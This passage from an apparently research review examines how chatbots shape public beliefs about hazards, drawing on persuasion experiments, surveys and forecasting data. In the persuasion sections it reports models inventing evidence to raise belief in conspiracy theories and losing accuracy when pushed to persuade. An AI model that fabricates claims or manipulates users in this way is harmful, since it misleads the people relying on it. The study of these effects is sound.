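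A model could give a handwashing leaflet full marks and still exaggerate the danger of the infection, or it could simply rate messages generously. Its scores for health messages therefore don't show how likely it would judge the next pandemic to be, or whether it would exaggerate a vaccine's side effects. Two results from earlier sections suggest that models may overstate danger. Models showed more concern than people about health risks on questionnaires, and Spiro's three models overestimated the chance that events would happen. But neither result comes from a test of pandemic or vaccine estimates.

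Lacombe and colleagues extended their test of overconfidence to health, using 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. They concluded that their climate findings apply more widely. Like the IPCC's labels, these categories measure certainty rather than the size of the risk. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in the top category because the evidence against them is strong, but smoking is far more dangerous. A chatbot that gave the correct category without explaining it could leave users with a badly wrong idea of the risk.

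Chatbots are likely to make different kinds of error about vaccines and new outbreaks. Health agencies have measured the side effects of established vaccines in large numbers of people, so a chatbot with web search can look up the rates, much as Gemini could find the IPCC's labels. A new virus may not appear in the training text. Every chatbot then depends on the first reports, which often make a disease look deadlier than it is. Suppose 1,000 people catch a virus, doctors test only the 100 sickest, and ten of those die. The death rate is 10 percent among confirmed cases but 1 percent among everyone infected.

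If several chatbots repeated the 10 percent figure without this explanation, they would share an error from the early statistics. They would also tend to drop the figure at about the same time, once health agencies published better numbers. Beliefs could therefore rise and fall together even if the models shared only the pages they searched. Researchers could test this by giving several models only the reports available in the first weeks of a past outbreak and comparing their estimates with what scientists later learned. The test would work best with models whose training ended before the outbreak, since newer models may have been trained on the later findings.

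### Judging a risk and taking one

Many studies of language models and risk offer the models gambles. The results describe risk attitudes, meaning willingness to accept a danger, not estimates of how large the danger is. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* measured the two separately. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone, ranked the urgency of medical cases and invested money. In each task, they rated how risky the situation was, then chose how cautiously to act.

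Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution across the tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money.

The researchers also found that the models' attitudes covered a narrower range than people's. Some of that difference could be due to sample size. Six people picked at random from a bell-shaped distribution typically span about half the range of 100 people from the same distribution, so six models would look less varied than 100 people even if models and people were equally diverse.

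Models' choices about gambles can also depend heavily on what else is in the prompt. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), researchers showed models reports of human experiments before offering them lotteries. The models' choices followed whichever experiment they had been shown, and they accepted 51 percent more lotteries after one report than after another. It made little difference whether the experiment had involved more than 10,000 people or fewer than 50. The paper did not test how models treat evidence about hazards, but if they treat it the same way, a chatbot that searches the web could give a small, alarming study as much weight as a large, reassuring one.

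## How strongly chatbots can persuade when told to

A chatbot that exaggerates a danger affects public opinion only if its users believe it. Most of what researchers know about uptake, meaning how far users' views move toward a chatbot's answer, comes from experiments in which the researchers choose a position and instruct a chatbot to persuade people of it.

### The standard experiment

Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100, exchange messages with the chatbot for several minutes, and then rate the statement again. A control group does the same but chats about something unrelated, such as whether cats make better companions than dogs. Suppose the statement is that a town should build a levee. If average agreement rises from 40 to 52 among people who discussed the levee and from 40 to 41 in the control group, the chatbot's effect is 11 points. Researchers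 assign people to conversations at random, so the difference can't arise because worried people sought out worrying material, which is the usual objection to research on television. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) uses much the same design to test warnings.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A typical version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with its position at the start. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41 percent further than reading a 200-word message it had written.

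Tailoring arguments to each user, which many people fear, added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training, were 3.5 points apart. A developer could therefore make its chatbot more persuasive to every user in a single update, even if the chatbot's position on a hazard stayed the same.

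### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight instructions, including one to tell stories and one to appeal to the user's moral values, and found that telling chatbots to supply facts was the most effective. Chatbots told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change, and the number of such claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across everything they tested.

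However, the chatbots also became less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a chatbot told to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, its accuracy fell slightly but it did not become significantly more persuasive.

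*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) later tested the same fact-heavy instruction on newer models, with mixed results, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The instruction made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. These figures are changes in the share of people supporting a policy, so they are not comparable with points on a 0 to 100 scale. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those in which the chatbot urged a concrete action, such as signing a petition, were much more persuasive. The urging may have been a result of persuasion rather than its cause, since a chatbot has more reason to suggest a petition to someone who is already starting to agree.

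### Debaters, canvassers and a slower chatbot

If facts are what persuade, chatbots have an advantage because they write faster than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this by having models compete with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The persuaders included canvassers from a professional fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

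| Persuader | Effect compared with control (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coached debaters practiced against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this helped them only slightly. The AI normally answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Limiting it to roughly the debaters' speed and length had a much larger effect than coaching. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

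Besides changing the number of facts, the limits gave participants less to read and more time to think of objections. The researchers acknowledge that long, fast replies may leave people less opportunity to evaluate what they read. Commercial chatbots also answer quickly and often at length, so they should keep much of this advantage when a user asks about a virus, whichever explanation is right.

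Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. A chatbot that confidently exaggerates a hazard would probably not lose much credibility for it.

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

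### How long the effects last

Most of the change in attitudes faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers offered the donors another £1, about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

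In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The studies used different models and participants, so they don't measure one continuous decline, but together they suggest that more than half the effect disappears within weeks and most of the rest within a year. The small effect left after ten months also suggests that participants weren't only being polite to the researchers, since they would have had little reason to keep that up for so long.

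### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are closer to beliefs about hazards than policy opinions are, because policy opinions are partly about values, while conspiracy theories make factual claims, often about a hidden danger. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory they accepted and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it using evidence that addressed their reasons, and belief fell by about 20 percent. Unlike the political effects, this reduction had hardly faded two months later.

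The same researchers then tested which features of the conversation were necessary. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the usual conversation lowered average belief from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. It worked about as well when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or halved the length of the replies. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had an estimated 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation.

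The result for shorter replies and the finding that more claims persuade more could both be right, though they seem to conflict. The shorter replies contained about a third fewer claims, or 8.5 fewer per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would reduce the effect by about 2.6 points, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points.

A chatbot can shift a group's average belief a long way without making its members' beliefs more alike. In *Just the Facts*, the AI argued against every participant's theory, but their beliefs ended up further apart because some people gave up their theory while others barely changed their minds. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of belief ratings rose from 15.6 before the usual conversation to 24.6 after it. The starting spread was artificially small, because the researchers admitted only people who rated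 their theory at 50 or above. A sample that included skeptics might have shown narrowing.

### Persuading people of things that are false

Chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about. In the first, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version had about the same effects. One participant was 49 percent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior, and 99 percent sure after the chatbot supplied invented evidence.

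Truth had some advantages, since arguments against a theory were more likely than arguments for it to produce very large changes in belief, of 40 points or more. Arguments against a theory also made participants much less willing to share posts supporting it, while arguments for a theory had little effect on sharing. In the first experiment, a second conversation in which the AI corrected its false claims reversed the harm, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

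A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and left the chatbot about as good at arguing against a theory. Belief rose less partly because the chatbot sometimes started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. The instruction didn't eliminate the problem, because true statements can mislead when a chatbot chooses them selectively. A chatbot could exaggerate a vaccine's dangers by describing several real cases of harm without mentioning how many people had received the vaccine.

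The fourth experiment compared newer models, which the researchers explicitly allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. Given the same instructions, leading chatbots can therefore push users in opposite directions, which makes it harder for one campaign to misuse them all at once.

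### Climate change, vaccines and fear

There is less evidence about hazards themselves. *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* applied the tailored approach to 1,947 people who had reservations about climate change or climate action. Only 15 percent gave the most common reservation, that the climate changes naturally. Another 10 percent felt overwhelmed by the problem. A good answer to the first group would make climate change seem more threatening, but a good answer to the second might make it feel less so. Both groups could become more willing to act while their perceptions of the risk moved in opposite directions.

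*The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism*, a research summary in *Nature Climate Change*, reports that talking with ChatGPT made climate skeptics less skeptical, but the effects were modest, varied between studies and tended to fade. Costello and colleagues cite earlier work in which models also had some success in reducing vaccine skepticism.

Believing that a hazard exists is also different from dreading it. The closest experiments to testing feelings about risk use AI to write stories. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people worked with an AI system on a story about their own lives under different policies on science funding or satellite cybersecurity. This made the risk feel 0.36 to 0.38 standard deviations closer than reading a short prepared scenario did. If feelings of closeness follow a bell curve, that would move an average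 person to about the 64th percentile. Policy attitudes shifted clearly on satellite cybersecurity but much less on science funding.

Messages can strengthen people's feelings without changing their opinions. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the future. Some of the letters were written as if by the parent's own child. The letters increased concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. They also made good outcomes seem less likely, so a message meant to inspire people could make them more pessimistic.

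The closest evidence on concern about AI comes from a public event rather than a chatbot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University before and after a talk and discussion. The median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent, and people who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. People who choose to attend such a talk are hardly typical. The effect of persuasion also depends on what people already believe. The models in Kauk's survey typically answered 10 percent to a similar question, so a chatbot might have reassured most of this audience but alarmed someone who had never considered the danger.

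### Why people argue less with a machine

People may also resist an AI's arguments less than another person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own view, and changed their minds more.

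The proposed explanation is that arguing back strengthens a belief, because it makes people think of more reasons for it. Participants saw little point in arguing with a machine whose opinion they considered fixed. When the researchers told them that the AI could change its mind, they argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. It also shrank when participants received a message they could not reply to, Tomaino reports.

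This may not apply to every subject. *Just the Facts* cites an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs about equally whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. Perhaps evidence matters more for factual claims than for exercise schedules, or perhaps people see an expert as being as hard to win over as a machine.

If the finding does extend to hazards, chatbots might make perceptions of risk more alike. Kasperson and colleagues expected conversations among friends to make those perceptions diverge. Two friends who argue about nuclear power, for example, may each come away with more reasons for what they already thought. If each talked to a chatbot instead, they might defend their positions less and end up closer together. Nobody seems to have tested this, and someone who asks whether the tap water is safe often has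 no position to defend.

### From points to uptake

The model of a town with a shared adviser uses uptake, so changes in belief measured in points have to be converted. For an experiment on a factual claim, a rough estimate of uptake is the change in belief divided by the distance from the starting belief to the position the chatbot argued for, where 100 means "true" and 0 means "false".

| Conversation | Average belief at the start | Change | Uptake |
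| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argues for a theory the participant is unsure about | 55 | +13.6 | 0.30 |
| Argues against a theory the participant is unsure about | 55 | –12.1 | 0.22 |
| Argues against a theory the participant believes | 80.5 | –13.1 | 0.16 |

The first two rows come from the earliest of the four experiments on promoting conspiracies. The last row comes from the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, after subtracting the change in the control group. Some newer models were more persuasive. If participants in the fourth experiment also started near 55, Claude Opus 4.6 had an uptake of about 0.5 when it argued for a theory. A chatbot trying hard to persuade therefore seems to produce an immediate uptake of roughly 0.15 to 0.5. The true figures would be higher if participants thought the chatbot was arguing for something less than certainty.

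This range is probably near the upper limit of how much ordinary use can change beliefs people already hold, because the chatbots were trying to persuade and the researchers paid participants for their attention. Even so, some participants left. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), a trial on vaccinating children against HPV, 19 percent of parents in the chatbot groups did not answer the main question straight afterwards, compared with about 10 percent of those who received no message. Simon (2026) also argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that success in experiments may be hard to turn into real-world influence.

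The effect also fades over time. In the earlier flood example, the town's average belief fell by 2.4 points. If that drop faded as much as the AI's effect did over five to ten months, about 0.35 points would remain. Repeated conversations could restore the effect, but perhaps not as fully as the model assumes. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people stayed partly anchored to their first opinions even after repeated exposure to AI arguments.

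Uptake could be much higher for a new hazard. Someone who has never heard of a virus has no opinion to defend and may adopt whatever death rate the chatbot gives, which would put uptake close to 1. Persuasion experiments rarely cover such cases because they usually test whether an existing belief changes. Familiarity may help explain why chatbots' effects differed between elections. Waldron reports that chatbots moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris in 2024, but moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points. Americans may have already heard most of the arguments, though the three elections differed in many other ways.

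The people who use chatbots most may also be the hardest to persuade. Costello and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, while those who used it often changed them less. If that holds for hazards, multiplying the average change in belief by the number of people reached overstates how much a single round of conversations shifts public opinion.

The researchers decided which side each chatbot took, so none of these experiments can establish which way public opinion would shift. In the election studies, they assigned the sides at random so that the experiments would not move opinion overall. To measure the direction, researchers would need to test chatbots that nobody has told what to argue.

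## What ordinary chatbot use does to beliefs

Most people who ask a chatbot about a virus or a heatwave get an answer that nobody designed to persuade them. The effect of those answers on public opinion depends first on how many people ask.

### How many people ask

Only 10 percent of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its international Digital News Report. Just 1 percent call chatbots their main source of news. Weekly use is 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest.

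These users mostly follow the news closely. Weekly use is 18 percent among the most intensive news consumers but 7 percent among people who get news once a day. It is also above average on the far left and the far right. These people hear about hazards from many other sources and probably hold firmer opinions than most, so their beliefs may be harder to change.

People also ask chatbots about risks outside the news, such as whether a mole looks cancerous. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of American adults used chatbots for some purpose in June 2026. In August 2024, 33 percent said they had ever used one, though Pew worded the question slightly differently then.

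For health, the answer depends heavily on what the survey asks. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*; two polls by the health policy organization KFF, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) and a tracking poll published in June 2026; and an earlier Pew survey that PBS reported.

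| What American adults say they do | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Pew) | 34% |
| Used chatbots for health information in the past year (KFF) | 32% |
| Use AI for health information at least monthly (KFF) | 29% |
| Get health information from chatbots at least sometimes (earlier Pew survey) | about 20% |

The monthly figure was 17 percent two years earlier. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the biggest increases in use were among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older.

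All of these figures are well above the share of people who ask a chatbot about any one hazard. Pew's eight reasons for using chatbots for health information include learning more about a diagnosis (22 percent), understanding lab results (20 percent) and deciding whether to see a doctor (15 percent). Someone who asks only about her own cholesterol doesn't see what the chatbot would say about bird flu. People also use other sources, and about 85 percent of Americans get health information from health care providers at least sometimes.

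AI-written search summaries may reach more people than chatbots do. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60 percent of American adults read AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. Readers don't have to decide to consult an AI system, and the summaries all come from one company. However, Google turns them off for some searches about breaking news and shows original reporting instead, so they may reach fewer people at the start of an outbreak.

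Suppose a chatbot's answer about some hazard is 20 points above the public's average belief, and everyone who uses chatbots for news in a given week asks about it. With a reach of 10 percent and an uptake of 0.3, the formula for the shift in the average belief gives a rise of 0.6 points. The rise would be 3.6 points if everyone who reads AI Overviews saw the same answer and changed their beliefs as much, but a short summary is unlikely to persuade as well as a conversation.

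### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took the other side

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups to test persuasion in everyday chatbot use. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

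Eight weeks of secret arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The effect may be small because covert arguments are weak, or because people hardly ever discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If the topic came up for only one user in ten, and each of those users moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would be 0.036. Which explanation is right matters little for economic policy as long as people's habits stay the same, but it matters a lot for hazards, because an outbreak could lead millions of people to raise the subject in the same week.

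The experiment is relevant to whether chatbots make attitudes more alike, because its chatbot pushed supporters and opponents of the policy toward each other. If attitudes follow a bell curve and everyone moves the same distance toward the other side of the average, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would reduce the spread by about 3 percent, and a shift of 0.36 by about 25 percent. So even a chatbot built to bring people together would have made them only slightly more alike.

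This experiment did not test a shared chatbot with a bias of its own, which would instead push everyone in the same direction. It also had no group without a chatbot, so if the unmodified chatbot leaned one way on the policy, it could have moved all three groups, and comparing them would not reveal the shift.

### When nobody tells the chatbot what to argue

Evidence is mixed on whether chatbots change people's opinions when they aren't instructed to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary informational conversations with ones in which a model was instructed to argue for a side. The pooled persuasive effect was 3.5 percentage points. The informational conversations had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

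*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Participants talked with a voice chatbot and rated their opinions on a scale from –5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). A chatbot told to argue "not far enough" moved opinions 0.96 points in that direction, relative to a control group. A chatbot given no side to argue still moved them 0.37 points in the same direction, more than a third as far.

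If the model's own leaning caused that movement, it could also shift the views of a whole population. The movement could instead have come from talking the issue through, which may bring up considerations people had missed. The two studies are compatible if an informational conversation changes people's views only when the information is new to them or favors one side.

Factual questions are closer to what people ask about hazards. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans rated statements from 0 to 100, read an AI response, and rated them again. Some statements were factual claims, for which the AI always gave a correct answer to a related question. Others were opinions, which the AI was equally likely to support or oppose.

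The share of judgments that agreed with the AI rose from 63.3 to 80.0 percent for facts and from 50.0 to 65.2 percent for opinions. The gains were similar in size, but there was less initial disagreement about facts, so the responses removed 46 percent of it, compared with 30 percent for opinions. A plain answer to a factual question can therefore be quite persuasive, even without a conversation.

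Individual reactions varied a great deal:

| What happened after the AI's response | Share of judgments |
| --- | --- |
| Switched to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Already agreed, and became more certain | 28.7% |
| Still disagreed, but less strongly | 9.0% |
| Did not change | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

Many people in the last row had misread the response. Only 12.2 percent of judgments moved away from what participants thought the AI's position was. So even if a chatbot gives everyone the same answer about a vaccine, people can come away with different ideas of what it said.

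Wu and colleagues also varied the style of the responses. Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also changed beliefs but led fewer people to switch sides, and hedged ones made people more likely to move away from the AI's position. The researchers' model left out words such as "might" and "possibly" unless instructed to include them. Ordinary chatbot prose is often detailed and rarely hedged, so it may be close to the most persuasive style they tested.

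Their participants were a favorable audience, though. About 85 percent had a bachelor's degree, and 94 percent reported at least moderate trust in AI. The researchers also paid a bonus for accuracy on the factual claims, which gave participants a good reason to take advice.

### Who believes the answer

In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to check climate claims, then rated the credibility of the claims and of ChatGPT's responses. The ratings depended mainly on the participants themselves. People gave higher ratings if they accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, were younger or already knew ChatGPT. The ratings were also somewhat related to features of the responses, including how positive they were and how much content they contained.

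Finding a chatbot credible doesn't necessarily change a person's beliefs, but if the two go together, people who already agree with a chatbot will also move a larger share of the way toward its answer. That would make people's beliefs converge less, and could even push them further apart. Suppose a skeptic rates the seriousness of climate change at 20 out of 100, a concerned neighbor rates it at 70, and a chatbot's answer amounts to 90. If both have an uptake of 0.3, meaning they move 30% of the way toward the chatbot's answer, they end up at 41 and 76, and the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 35. If the skeptic's uptake is only 0.05 and the neighbor's is still 0.3, they end up at 23.5 and 76, and the gap grows to 52.5.

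The chat format may make errors more believable. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* compared how credible people found the same health texts in different formats. Participants rated true texts as more credible than false ones overall, but they found false texts more credible in a chatbot conversation than in an online article. A discussion forum had a similar effect, so the cause may be the conversational format rather than AI.

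In a KFF poll on vaccine myths, people who used social media or AI at least weekly for health information were more likely to believe false claims about vaccines. This is poor evidence that chatbots caused these beliefs. The comparison groups chatbots with social media, and distrust of doctors could lead people both to believe the myths and to look for advice elsewhere. People without a trusted health care provider were also more likely to believe the false claims.

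### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Spiro looked for signs that chatbots had influenced the forecasts people make on Metaculus. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and 179 questions were open both before and after that date. For each one, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 1 with the first one after February 1, 2023. (The community forecast is a median that gives recent predictions more weight.) If forecasters had started copying chatbots, the community forecast should have moved toward the models' forecasts.

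It did, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models can both approach the truth without influencing each other. Suppose the community gives an event a 40 percent chance, a model gives it 10 percent, and the event never happens. As evidence comes in, the community might drop to 30 percent, closer to the model's forecast, without anyone consulting a chatbot.

Spiro therefore used a regression to separate movement toward the actual outcome from movement toward the models. For every 10-point gap between the community's old forecast and the models' forecast, the community moved an extra 0.23 points toward the models, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

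That coefficient, 0.023, plays roughly the same role as reach times uptake in the model of the town. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from –0.027 to 0.073. The flood example used a reach of 0.4 and an uptake of 0.3, which multiply to 0.12. The interval excludes an influence of that size but includes one half as large, 0.06. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect it reliably, but the number would be about 1,300 on the usual assumption that standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size.

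The timing is a bigger problem, because the later forecasts date from about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people could have made a habit of consulting it. Spiro also measured the shift toward GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were not available in early 2023. The first version of ChatGPT may have leaned the same way, but the study did not test it. The result is therefore very weak evidence about forecasters who use chatbots now.

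Spiro also found no fall in the variance of community forecasts, but this doesn't rule out narrowing. The test measured how much the community forecast varied from one question to another, not how much forecasters disagreed about the same question. Forecasters could agree completely on every question while the community forecasts still ranged from 2 percent on one to 95 percent on another.

Spiro's third study compared models' and people's errors by topic. In the table, a positive number means forecasts overestimated the chance of "yes" by that many percentage points on average.

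| Topic | Models | People, before ChatGPT | People, after ChatGPT | Questions before / after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 | 20 / 11 |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 | –6.5 | 90 / 19 |
| Health | +12.1 | –1.6 | +16.8 | 34 / 6 |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 | 31 / 15 |
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 | –8.1 | 16 / 8 |

People's errors across the five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors before ChatGPT and –0.28 afterwards. Spiro concludes that the models learned errors people were already making, and worries that the models will make those errors harder to correct. For example, a forecaster who overestimates the risk of a new technology might change her mind after talking to a colleague who disagrees, but a chatbot that had learned the same overestimate would reinforce her view.

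The idea is plausible, but five topics are very few. Without technology, which had only 16 early questions, the first correlation drops to 0.55. The measure also has the same flaw as Spiro's comparison of the models with one another. If many technologies arrived later than almost anyone expected, people and models would both look too optimistic about technology, even if they reasoned in different ways.

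The later reversal could easily be chance, because it rests on about 60 questions and Spiro's own test found no significant change. People's errors did become more like the models' on health, the topic closest to public hazards, but that result rests on six questions.

Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to these models, because the community's average squared error was 0.084, while the best model's was 0.161. Someone who has never estimated the chance of an epidemic has much more to gain from asking a model.

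### Writing alike and thinking alike

Much of the evidence that chatbots make people more alike is about how they write. Sourati and colleagues' review discusses language, perspective and reasoning separately, and the evidence is most direct for language. When people have a model polish their Reddit posts, essays or news articles, the texts become more alike in complexity, and the writer's age, gender or politics become harder to guess. In creative writing experiments, people helped by ChatGPT produced ideas that were more detailed but also more similar to one another's.

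Chatbots could make people's stated views of a risk more alike without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose one neighbor is terrified of a planned nuclear plant, another is only uneasy, and both ask a chatbot to tidy up their letters to the council. Both letters may come back in the same measured tone. A council that judged public opinion from its mail would then think the neighbors' views had become more alike, even though neither neighbor's view had changed.

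Sourati and colleagues note that people increasingly use models to help answer open-ended survey questions about their beliefs and behavior. Researchers who measure fear from the wording of those answers could mistake more uniform prose for more uniform fear. Numerical ratings, like those in the Basel Risk Norms, are less prone to this problem.

Some of the evidence on perspective is about the models themselves. In one study that the review cites, researchers gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values 1,000 times, and its answers varied much less than those of people from a range of cultures. This finding does not show how a model's answers affect the people who read them.

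The review's most direct evidence on belief is an experiment in which people wrote about social media with help from a model that the researchers had set up to favor one side. Participants tended to write what the model favored, and their opinions then shifted in the same direction in a later survey. What people write can therefore affect what they believe, at least for a while. A person who lets a chatbot draft a worried message to the school about measles might end up more worried. But the model in the experiment had a built-in slant, and Sourati and colleagues say the field still lacks studies that follow people's thinking over long periods of chatbot use.

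### Does laboratory persuasion carry over to daily life?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems can persuade people better than professional canvassers in experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this has not translated into real-world influence. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, one campaign reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters its chatbots texted had replied. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. The foreign influence operations that OpenAI has documented also failed to find real audiences, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

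Tadepalli's explanation is that people in experiments volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Simon also considers attention the harder part of persuasion. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. If most of that cost comes from reaching people, making chatbots more persuasive can reduce it only to a limited extent.

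The election results are weak support for this argument. Polls can miss for many reasons, advertisements differ from conversations, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The reply rate is more convincing evidence that voters ignored the chatbots, but it doesn't show that the chatbots failed to persuade those who listened. Of the people who replied, 10 to 20 percent kept talking for an hour or more.

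Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. That is a good argument about economic policy, where the subject has to come up before a chatbot can persuade anyone. It is much less reassuring about hazards, because worried people raise the subject themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot whether eggs are safe to eat during a bird flu outbreak is already paying attention and wants an answer. Tadepalli's case is also explicitly limited to politics and social media.

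People who ask about a new hazard have no settled opinion to defend, and Tomaino's experiments suggest that they would argue less with an AI than with a person even if they did. An answer may also change their beliefs without being intended to persuade them. Costello and colleagues found that evidence was key to reducing conspiracy beliefs, and an ordinary answer about a hazard usually contains plenty of it.

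People who choose to use chatbots also trust them more than other people do. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44 percent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. An experiment that assigns people at random includes many who would never have asked a chatbot, so it could understate how readily those who do ask accept the answers. Among people who use chatbots for news, 33 percent also ask them whether a news source is reliable. A wrong answer could make it harder for accurate reporting to correct the chatbot's other mistakes.

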